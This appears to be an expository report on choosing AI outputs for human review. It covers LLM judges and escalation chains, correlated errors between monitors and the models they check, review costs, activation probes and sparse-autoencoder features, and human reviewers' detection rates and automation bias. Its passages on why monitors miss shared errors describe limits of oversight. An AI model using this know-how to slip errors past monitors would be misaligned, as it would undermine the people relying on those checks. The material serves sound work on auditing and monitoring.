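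The monitor also needs something to check the answer against. When Li and colleagues supplied evidence with short factual answers, their best-known judges matched the labels 87% to 90% of the time. On 200 general responses with no reference material, three judges matched human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their average confidence was still 91% to 96%, so a review queue built from those confidence scores would have been close to random.

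In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used verdicts without probabilities to decide which items in two logic datasets people should relabel first. Each item pairs English text with a logical formula meant to express the same thing. GPT-4 wrote the formulas in MALLS. Two people with training in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS and found about 42% of the formulas in each sample were wrong.

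The best judge was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. It read the text, the formula and the meaning of each symbol, then returned "yes", "no" or "?", with "?" used for uncertain cases and ambiguous sentences. If the verdict was "no" or "?", the model also wrote a replacement formula. The review queue started with malformed outputs, followed by the "?", "no" and "yes" cases. The "?" cases came before the "no" cases because reviewers would be checking the replacement formulas, which were wrong more often after a "?".

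| Share of items a person must check to reach 90% accuracy | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas rewritten from scratch by Gemma, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma's verdicts and replacements, ordered by verdict | 20% | 5% |

Much of this gain came from the rewriting. In MALLS, 58 of the 100 original formulas were right, so checking five items could raise that to 63 at most. The model's own replacements must account for at least 27 of the 32 extra correct formulas. Automatic replacement also introduced errors into up to 5% of the formulas in a third dataset, where all the originals were right.

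This test simulated the human checks and assumed that the reviewer never made a mistake. The two real annotators initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct for 9% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items.

### Handing on the doubtful cases

A cheap monitor can settle the easy cases and pass the others to a stronger model or a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model judged which of two summaries people would prefer. If its confidence was below a threshold, the next model took over. If GPT-4 was not confident enough, the system gave no verdict. In an audit, those cases would go to a person.

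To measure confidence, the researchers showed the model a few examples labelled by one human annotator and asked for its verdict. They repeated this with examples from other annotators and averaged the probabilities, so confidence fell when the verdict depended on whose examples the model had seen. They then used a method similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's to set confidence thresholds for a target rate of agreement with people, based on 500 human-labelled comparisons.

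With a target of 90% agreement, the chain gave verdicts on 55.7% of the comparisons, leaving about 44% without one. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every comparison.

Li and colleagues tested a chain of two current models that judge which of two answers is better. JEV, a commercial service that returns probabilities but writes no text, judges each pair first and passes doubtful cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs, the chain sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. On two harder sets of problems, the chain was as accurate as GPT-6, but it sent 74% of pairs on and saved only a quarter of the price. JEV did nearly as well as GPT-6 when it could tell which answer was better by reading them, and much worse when it had to work through mathematics, code or logic.

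Escalation can't fix errors that the stronger model repeats. Across the main benchmarks, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with full confidence. About 50 were wrong according to the labels, though some of those labels are mistaken. GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332, so passing these cases to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem when models graded work against written criteria. On JEV's most confident errors, 96% of the verdicts from three cheaper language models repeated JEV's answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Part of the overlap may come from the models reading the criteria differently from the human graders, which would count as a shared error here. Whatever the cause, escalating from JEV to one of these models gained at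 most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, so escalating from one model to another mainly saves money.

Another option is to give the same judge more evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system in which an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again. If it is still uncertain, it flags the case for human review, though the study did not include any human reviewers.

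The cost of a review matters much more when a person does it. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks the rules. The model can also answer that the evidence is insufficient or that the policy doesn't cover the case. A second, simpler model combines these answers with token probabilities and stated confidence to predict whether the verdict is correct. The researchers estimated that a human review costs about 64% as much as an error. By the break-even rule, even a perfect reviewer would be worth paying only for verdicts with more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

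### Two reviews by one model or by two

If there is time for two model reviews, the second could come from the same model or a different one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these options on ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 in Korean and planted five errors in each.

The experiment had ten review conditions with 90 sessions each. In four conditions, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed Claude's work, with or without the original request. Reviewers looked for factual errors, contradictions, practical problems, possible misunderstandings and omissions, and recorded the location and a description of each one. A program then matched these findings to the planted errors.

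In the main comparison, reviewers saw only the artifact, and Claude started a new conversation each time. The comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews leaves out one artifact because a session failed.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, 29 artifacts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

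The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer for these artifacts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a stronger one. Using a different model didn't always help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new conversation.

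The two models also missed many of the same planted errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96. About 70% of each model's findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real defects.

Song discloses serious problems with the records. The 360 Claude sessions have no raw model output, only files of results transcribed by the session running the experiment. In one run of 30 reviews, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and 14 failed sessions with outside models, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified. The 42.7% figure depends on those records.

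The method for matching findings to planted errors may also have favoured the outside models, because it relied on Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand, and a finding on the right line could count even if it described a different problem. Results also varied between runs, with Claude finding 56 planted errors in its first run, then 37 and 29. Depending on the runs chosen, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and the Claude pair 30.0% to 42.7%, so both headline figures are at the top of their ranges.

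Song also reanalysed published results from a different benchmark, where reviews by two different models found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the same model. This difference could easily be due to chance.

### When both models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On HELM, a leaderboard with answers from 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

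The effect on an audit is easy to calculate if the monitor answers each question itself and the system flags any disagreement. Take only the cases that the primary model gets wrong, and let q be the share of these that the monitor also gets wrong. In the other 1 − q, the monitor is right, so the answers differ and the system raises a flag. When both are wrong, let a be the share in which they give the same wrong answer. A different wrong answer still raises a flag, so an error gets through only when the monitor repeats it:

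share of errors missed = q × a

error recall = 1 − q × a

If the models' errors are independent, q equals the monitor's overall error rate. A monitor that gets 15% of four-option questions wrong would then miss 0.15 × 1/3, or 5%, of the primary model's errors. If instead q is 0.4 and a is 0.6, it would miss 24%. The 0.6 comes from HELM, while the 0.4 is illustrative.

The table applies both cases to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The monitor gets 150 wrong in each case.

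| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor also wrong on the 100 errors | 15 | 40 |
| Same wrong answer, so no flag | 5 | 24 |
| False alarms | 135 | 110 |
| Answers flagged | 230 | 186 |
| Residual risk if reviewers check every flag | 0.6% | 2.9% |

Shared errors also reduce the number of flags, so a team could mistake missed errors for better accuracy. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match (a = 1) and the monitor misses 40% of the errors. The head-scan programs had the same problem, as all five monitoring networks shared 138 errors.

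A q of 0.4 is plausible for a fairly accurate monitor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. Rearranged for q, it is:

q = p₂ + r × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₁) ÷ p₁)

Here p₁ is the primary model's error rate, p₂ is the monitor's, and r is the correlation between their errors. When Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models whether false claims were true, the average correlation was about 0.25. With the table's error rates of 10% and 15%, that gives a q of 0.42, so even this modest correlation nearly triples the monitor's error rate on the cases the primary model gets wrong.

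The problem also affects monitors that judge an answer they can see. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without a reference solution. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

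Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of that accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous errors may be rarer in routine work.

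Choosing a monitor from another developer may help, but the evidence is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checks by a different model family often helped more than checks by the same family, partly because models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues, who read verdicts from the models' internal activations, found that errors were less correlated across families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell by less than one percentage point with one method and rose slightly with another. The monitor's accuracy mattered more. An organisation should therefore compare candidate monitors by the share of known errors they catch, rather than assume that a model from another developer will make independent errors.

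Checking a model against its own repeated answers is even less reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller follow-up with Claude models suggested that models from different companies make some of the same confident errors.

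*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the share of questions that every model gets wrong limits how accurate any method of choosing among their answers can be. A monitor can still be useful on those questions if the models give different wrong answers, because it can use their disagreement to send the case to a person.

Some shared errors also appear as contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, and an auditor can detect it without knowing the right answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a model that accepts the false statement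 and rejects the true one.

### What a check costs

The table gives prices and accuracies from Li and colleagues. The accuracies are for 350 difficult pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where guessing would score 50%. The human price comes instead from the food-benefit simulation by Chohlas-Wood, in which ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $5.

| Checker | Price per 1,000 checks | Accuracy on difficult pairs |
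|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.04 | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 93.1% |
| Person, ten minutes each | $5,000 | not tested |

One human check at that price costs as much as about 410 checks by GPT-6. Even a one-minute human check, at 50 cents, would cost about 40 times as much as one by GPT-6. The ratio depends on the task, because longer material costs more to check with a model and experts such as radiologists earn more than $30 an hour.

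The human reviews that a monitor triggers cost far more than the monitor itself. In the shared-errors example, checking all 1,000 answers with GPT-6 would cost about $12, while reviewing the 186 flagged answers would cost $930, including $550 for false alarms. If reviewers don't have time for all 186, they can use the monitor's probabilities to choose which to check first.

Missing the 24 errors on which the models agree would cost even more, at $200 each or $4,800 in total. Suppose another monitor cost ten times as much as GPT-6 but repeated only 12 of those errors, with the same number of false alarms. It would add about $110 in fees and $60 in review costs. If reviewers corrected 80% of the 12 extra errors sent to them, the organisation would avoid $1,920 in losses.

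## Can signals inside the model choose better cases?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. It could save reviewers time by helping to choose better cases, so that they spend less time on correct predictions, or by helping them finish each case faster. Faster reviews depend on showing people explanations, whereas choosing better cases needs only a better score. Nearly all the scores described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs.

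### Activations, probes and features

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, partly with information that components called *attention heads* bring in from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. GPT-2 small, an open model, has 768 of them per token between one layer and the next. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but nobody can tell what they represent just by looking at them.

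To build a probe for auditing, an organisation collects past answers that experts have marked right or wrong, along with the activations behind each one. It then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + b

A *sparse autoencoder* is trained without marked answers. It is a separate network that converts the activations into a larger set of numbers, called *features*, and is trained to rebuild the original activations from them. Training penalises using many features at once, so only a minority are active for any one input. Some features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular name. Someone still has to work out what a feature responds to and why it would signal an error.

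### Two scores from one judgement

The comparison of a probe with Qwen2.5 7B's own judgement, described earlier, was one of six that Gulati and Wunder made. They used three open models and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. The same model receives the problem with its answer and judges whether the answer is right. The judge's score is the probability of "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO".
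3. The researchers run the judging prompt again and record the output of every attention head just before the verdict.
4. Using only training problems, they pick the 32 heads that best separate right answers from wrong ones and train five small neural networks on them. The probe's score is the average of the five outputs.
5. Each score ranks the same new answers, and the lowest-scoring 5% go to review.

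Each cell in the last two columns gives the judge's result, then the probe's. The last column is calculated from the other figures as recall times the error rate, divided by the budget.

| Model and problems | Answers wrong | Error recall | Reviews that found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 26% → 49% | 32% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 31% → 40% | 50% → 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 12% → 23% | 43% → 81% |
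| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 20% → 25% | 74% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 16% → 17% | 85% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 8% → 10% | 79% → nearly 100% |

The probe found a larger share of the errors in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points (median 7.4). For Gemma on GSM8K, 66 reviews found 39 errors instead of 21, so reviews of correct answers fell from 45 to 27. Some gains on MATH were small because there was little room for improvement. Llama got about half of those problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could reveal at most about a tenth of its errors, and the probe came very close to that limit.

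The advantage was less consistent with larger budgets. At 10%, the probe was clearly ahead in four of the six settings. At 20%, it no longer had a clear lead for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K, though it stayed ahead on MATH.

Instead of sending doubtful GSM8K answers to a person, Gulati and Wunder also tried having the model attempt those problems five more times and taking a majority vote. With 10% of problems selected, choosing them with the probe raised Llama's accuracy by 1.2 points more than choosing them with its judge, which was weak. For Gemma, the two methods did equally well. A score that identifies errors doesn't necessarily identify the ones that more attempts would fix. Using the vote on every problem corrected 120 of Llama's answers but made 28 correct ones wrong.

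The main expense is labelling. The probe needs thousands of answers from the same model and task, each marked right or wrong. Benchmarks come with an answer key, but an organisation would usually have to pay experts to mark the answers. At the prices in the earlier example, 5,000 labels at $5 each cost $25,000, and every extra error that reaches a reviewer saves $160 on average. The probe would save between $0.56 and $3.05 more than the judge per answer the model gives, depending on the setting. These extra savings would cover the cost of the labels after roughly 8,000 to 45,000 answers, if the probe keeps working for that long.

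### When the problems change

A probe may work less well on problems from a different set than the one it was trained on. Gulati and Wunder trained each probe on one problem set and tested it on the other. In all six tests, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained and tested on the same set. In five of the six, the judge's score, which needs no training, ranked errors better than the transferred probe.

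AUROC fell the most, to 0.595, when Llama's probe moved from GSM8K to MATH. After the same move, a simpler detector scored 0.771 using only seven surface features of the text, such as its length and the number of digits. The model's numerical precision and the length limit on its replies also differed between the two problem sets, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop.

For the probe variant whose AUROC fell to 0.448, the researchers estimated how surface features relate to the activations and subtracted that part, so that the probe wouldn't rely on those features. If the relationship is different for new problems, the subtraction removes the wrong amount and can distort the ranking.

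Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. Their probe read the activations at the exact words of the answer and detected errors better than earlier methods, but it carried over only between tasks that required similar skills. An organisation that changes its model or task should therefore expect to label new answers and retest the probe.

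### How much do the activations add?

The probe had one advantage over the judge in this comparison, because it was trained on thousands of marked answers and the judge's score used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same answers but with access only to the model's outputs.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a rival of this kind. It combined the prompt, the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They then measured how much a probe improved it on two cybersecurity tasks, here with Llama 3.1 8B:

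| AUROC | Outputs only | Probe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling catalogue identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

On the recall task, an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that was not in the catalogue. The probe did well on its own but added only 0.004 to the AUROC, because the outputs already contained almost all the same information. On the multiple-choice questions it added 0.039. That gain was 0.060 before the researchers gave the rival the full text of Llama's replies, so part of the probe's apparent benefit came from leaving readable text out of the comparison. The probe could still improve recall at a 5% review budget by more than these AUROC gains suggest.

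A probe may also be measuring how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using only activations recorded while a model read the question. Activations from a different model generally worked about as well as the model's own, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had a small advantage for factual questions (0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC) and none for mathematics. An organisation that buys access to a closed model could therefore try probing an open model on the same questions instead.

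Two other studies had similar results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the model's reasoning added little across questions once the comparison included question difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. That would help in choosing between two drafts, but choosing cases for review mostly requires comparing answers to different questions.

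Detecting a fault inside the model is also different from predicting a wrong answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong result into an early step of multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probe recognised the corrupted problems almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. But among those problems, it was close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong answer. They had trained the probe to detect the corruption, so a probe trained to predict wrong answers might still work. The result does show why an organisation should test a probe on the errors it wants to catch.

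### Truth or the model's own verdict

Suppose a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and, when asked, replies that this is correct. A probe that tracks truth should give the answer a low score, while one that tracks the model's own verdict, often called its belief, would give it a high score. Training a probe rarely separates truth from verdict, because the two usually match.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu built a simple probe from the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers, using either mathematics or questions about film actors, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, covering four models, the probe tended to rate the endorsed wrong answers as more likely to be right than the rejected right ones. A review queue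 based on such a score would tend to send the reviewer right answers that the model rejected and leave out wrong answers that it endorsed.

Lu kept only questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them with high confidence, so the study doesn't show how common these conflicts are. Gulati and Wunder did not test their probe on such cases, but it did find errors that ranked as safe by the "YES" probability, so it used information beyond the stated verdict. That information could be a signal of truth, or just a more detailed measure of the model's uncertainty.

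Other evidence suggests that activations often carry no information about whether an answer is true. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, in conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, a fixed probe's score moved with whichever answer the model kept. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that some false answers produce much the same activations as true ones, so standard detectors are ineffective on them, while other false answers form a distinct group and are easy to detect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers an explanation: whether to refuse is determined inside the model, so the activations must encode it, but correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

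### A feature that sends drafts to senior staff

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) estimates what a sparse-autoencoder feature could save in customer service. In the scenario, a language model drafts replies and sometimes addresses the wrong person. If the feature's activation passes a threshold, the draft goes to a senior agent before the customer sees it.

The assumed costs are $50 for an error that reaches a customer and $0.42 for a needless review, which is about 30 seconds of an agent's time. The ratio is 119 to 1. Munigety also assumes that 2% of drafts contain the error, and calculates the expected cost per draft as

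cost = error rate × share of errors missed × $50 + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate × $0.42

The cheapest policy used the feature alone with a threshold of 15. It caught 99% of the target cases with almost no false alarms, and cost $8.96 per 1,000 drafts, compared with $1,000 with no monitor. This remained the best policy for error rates from 0.5% to 10%. At 20%, it was cheaper to flag a draft when either the feature or a hand-written sentence parser raised an alarm. The monitor saved money as long as an error cost more than about $0.05.

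The formula leaves out the time agents spend on drafts that are wrong, and it assumes they correct every error. It also compares the monitor only with doing nothing. At these prices, the break-even probability is 0.42 ÷ 50, or 0.84%, so reviewing every draft would save money even without the monitor. The table adds the costs the formula omits.

| Cost per 1,000 drafts | Agents correct every error | Agents correct 80% |
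|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Review every draft | $420 | $620 |
| Review drafts flagged by the feature | $17 | $215 |

The saving would still be large if the feature could find the errors, but Munigety's experiment doesn't test that. GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". It chose the right name on every test prompt, so there were no errors to find. Each feature responded to a particular name, and the experiment tested whether it could distinguish sentences where that name was the right answer from sentences that didn't contain the name. A feature for "Mary" could be just as active when the model wrongly addresses Mary as when it does so correctly. To detect the mistake, the system would also need information about who the reply should address.

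The features also captured only part of what the model was doing. When Munigety switched off fifteen of them at once, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time, so it could reach an answer without them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that, in one realistic set-up, 77% of the features that appeared to match a concept may have been noise. It recommends using such features only to choose cases for closer review, and testing them again whenever someone retrains the autoencoder.

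### What it costs to run

A probe can add very little computing time because the model has already computed the activations. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, measured this in models that read images and text. Their monitors were designed to detect unsafe requests, not wrong answers, but the computing time should be similar. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe added 0.234 milliseconds per request, while a second pass through the model with safety instructions took 95.82 milliseconds, or 409 times as long. Reusing the stored image computations cut the ratio to 193.

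For a million requests handled one at a time, the probe would take about four minutes of computing and the second pass about 27 hours. Even at $10 an hour for hardware, the second pass would cost about $270, while having people check 5% of the same requests at $5 each would cost $250,000. The second pass is worth the extra computing if it chooses even slightly better cases, unless users can't wait another tenth of a second.

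Which monitor chose better cases depended on the model. The table gives the share of unsafe requests each monitor caught, with thresholds set to target a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Model and test set | Probe | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 30% | 56% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 35% | 10% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 40% | 26% |

These results are for images that were not in the training data. Using test data in which the same photographs could appear as in training inflated the Qwen probe's result on MSSBench from 30% to 88%. Moving a probe from one test set to the other reduced its AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.67.

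Gulati and Wunder's probe still needs a second pass, because it reads activations from the judging step. It takes slightly more compute than the judge's score. A probe that reads activations from the original answer would avoid the second pass, but their results don't show how well it would work.

### Does a probe count as interpretability?

A probe takes a model's internal activations as input but outputs only a number. The probe in the mathematics experiment feeds thousands of activations into small neural networks, which are no easier to understand than the confidence scores it is compared with. Gulati and Wunder claim only that the probe's score predicts errors, not that they have found where the model represents correctness.

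Simple probes arguably count as interpretability. If a weighted sum of activations can separate two kinds of input, the activations carry that distinction in an easily readable form, as in the arithmetic experiment with corrupted steps. But Lu's conflict cases show that a probe can predict correctness well overall while responding to something else. Sparse-autoencoder features come closer to an explanation because people can name them, but the fifteen that Munigety interpreted accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations.

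An organisation that only wants a better review queue can ignore the label. It matters more for the claim that *understanding* models makes review cheaper. The mathematics results support only the narrower claim that access to a model's activations can help. If a team knew why a probe gave certain answers low scores, it might be able to predict which new questions would make the probe fail. Otherwise, it has to pay experts to check new answers to find out where the probe fails.

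## Do reviewers catch the errors they are shown?

A probe or any other monitor can only put cases in front of a reviewer. The reviewer still has to notice each error and then correct it, so the benefit of an audit depends on three rates multiplied together:

share of errors corrected = error recall × detection rate × change rate

The *detection rate* is the share of errors in the queue that reviewers notice. The *change rate* is the share of noticed errors that they then correct. The earlier examples combined the two rates into a single figure of 80%.

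### A good queue and a weak review

The table uses the earlier example of a model that makes 10,000 predictions, 400 of them wrong. Reviewers have time for 1,000 checks at $5 each, and an uncaught error costs $200. The savings don't account for any correct predictions that reviewers wrongly change.

| Queue | Errors in it | Detection rate | Change rate | Errors corrected | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
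| Random tenth | 40 | 80% | 100% | 32 | $1,400 |
| Targeted tenth, 35% recall | 140 | 80% | 100% | 112 | $17,400 |
| Targeted tenth, 35% recall | 140 | 44% | 50% | 31 | $1,160 |
| Targeted tenth, 50% recall | 200 | 44% | 50% | 44 | $3,800 |
| Targeted tenth, 35% recall | 140 | 44% | 100% | 62 | $7,320 |

The targeted queue in the third row contains 3.5 times as many errors as the random queue in the first row, but slightly fewer get corrected because reviewers fix only 22% of the errors they see. This lower correction rate raises the break-even probability from 3.1% to 11.4%. A much better ranking would add 13 corrections, while getting reviewers to act on everything they notice would add 31.

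In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of officials' food-benefit casework, human correction mattered about as much as AI detection. Checking flags alone brought 19 jurisdictions below the penalty threshold when reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors flagged by the AI, and 17 when they corrected 60%. Weaker AI detection had the same effect. Failed corrections also used up review time.

An 80% detection rate is optimistic for many tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, collects published figures for the share of errors that people detect. The lowest is about 25% and the highest 92%. The tasks differed, and only some readers could check the text against its source. Physicians without the source caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions.

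### Second readings of Pap smears

*The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) reanalysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial of AutoPap, the machine that ranks smears for a second look. As in the earlier trial of AutoPap's selections, people made the errors. The figures count atypical squamous cells and anything more severe as abnormal.

| | Routine manual rescreening | AutoPap rescreening |
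|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cases missed | 73% | 34% |
| Abnormal cases found | 11 | 80 |
| Fall in the laboratory's miss rate | under 1 point | 5.7 points |

The 5.7 points are more than a quarter of the laboratory's original misses. At the low-grade lesion threshold, manual rescreening missed every case and AutoPap rescreening missed 58.8%, though there were few such cases.

If both miss rates refer to abnormal slides in the rescreening pile, manual rescreeners saw about 41 such slides (11 ÷ 0.27) and AutoPap rescreeners about 121 (80 ÷ 0.66). Better selection would then explain only part of the sevenfold difference in cases found, because AutoPap rescreeners would have seen three times as many abnormal slides and also caught 2.4 times as large a share of them. The abnormalities on the slides AutoPap selected may have been easier to see, or readers may have looked harder at slides they knew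 it had selected.

The abnormal slides that second readers miss also make error rates calculated from rescreening too low. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal smears and the first readers miss 200, a true miss rate of 20%. Second readers recheck every negative slide and find 27% of those misses, or 54. The laboratory then knows of 854 abnormal smears, including 54 that the first readers missed, and reports a miss rate of 6.3%. It would report a rate of zero if the second readers found none of the misses.

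The same thing can happen when people check a random sample of a model's predictions. If they caught 27% of the errors and raised no false alarms, a model that is wrong 4% of the time would appear to be wrong 1.1% of the time.

### Experts checking an AI judge

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) directly measured how well people detect a model's errors. The researchers built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos without the system's help. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own ratings.

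The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these passed their checks. The experts knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

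The targeted tenth contains 140 errors and 860 correct predictions. Reviewers like these would object to 62 of the errors and 86 of the correct predictions, so they would do more harm than good if they overruled the model every time they objected. But some of the false alarms may have been reasonable disagreements, because teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion and the experts' own blind ratings agreed only moderately.

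The experts revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. But an expert whose blind rating was already right had no reason to change it, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the AI's score stood unless someone overruled it.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, comes closer to that situation. Participants read short cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones.

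### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

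Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those offered sound advice.

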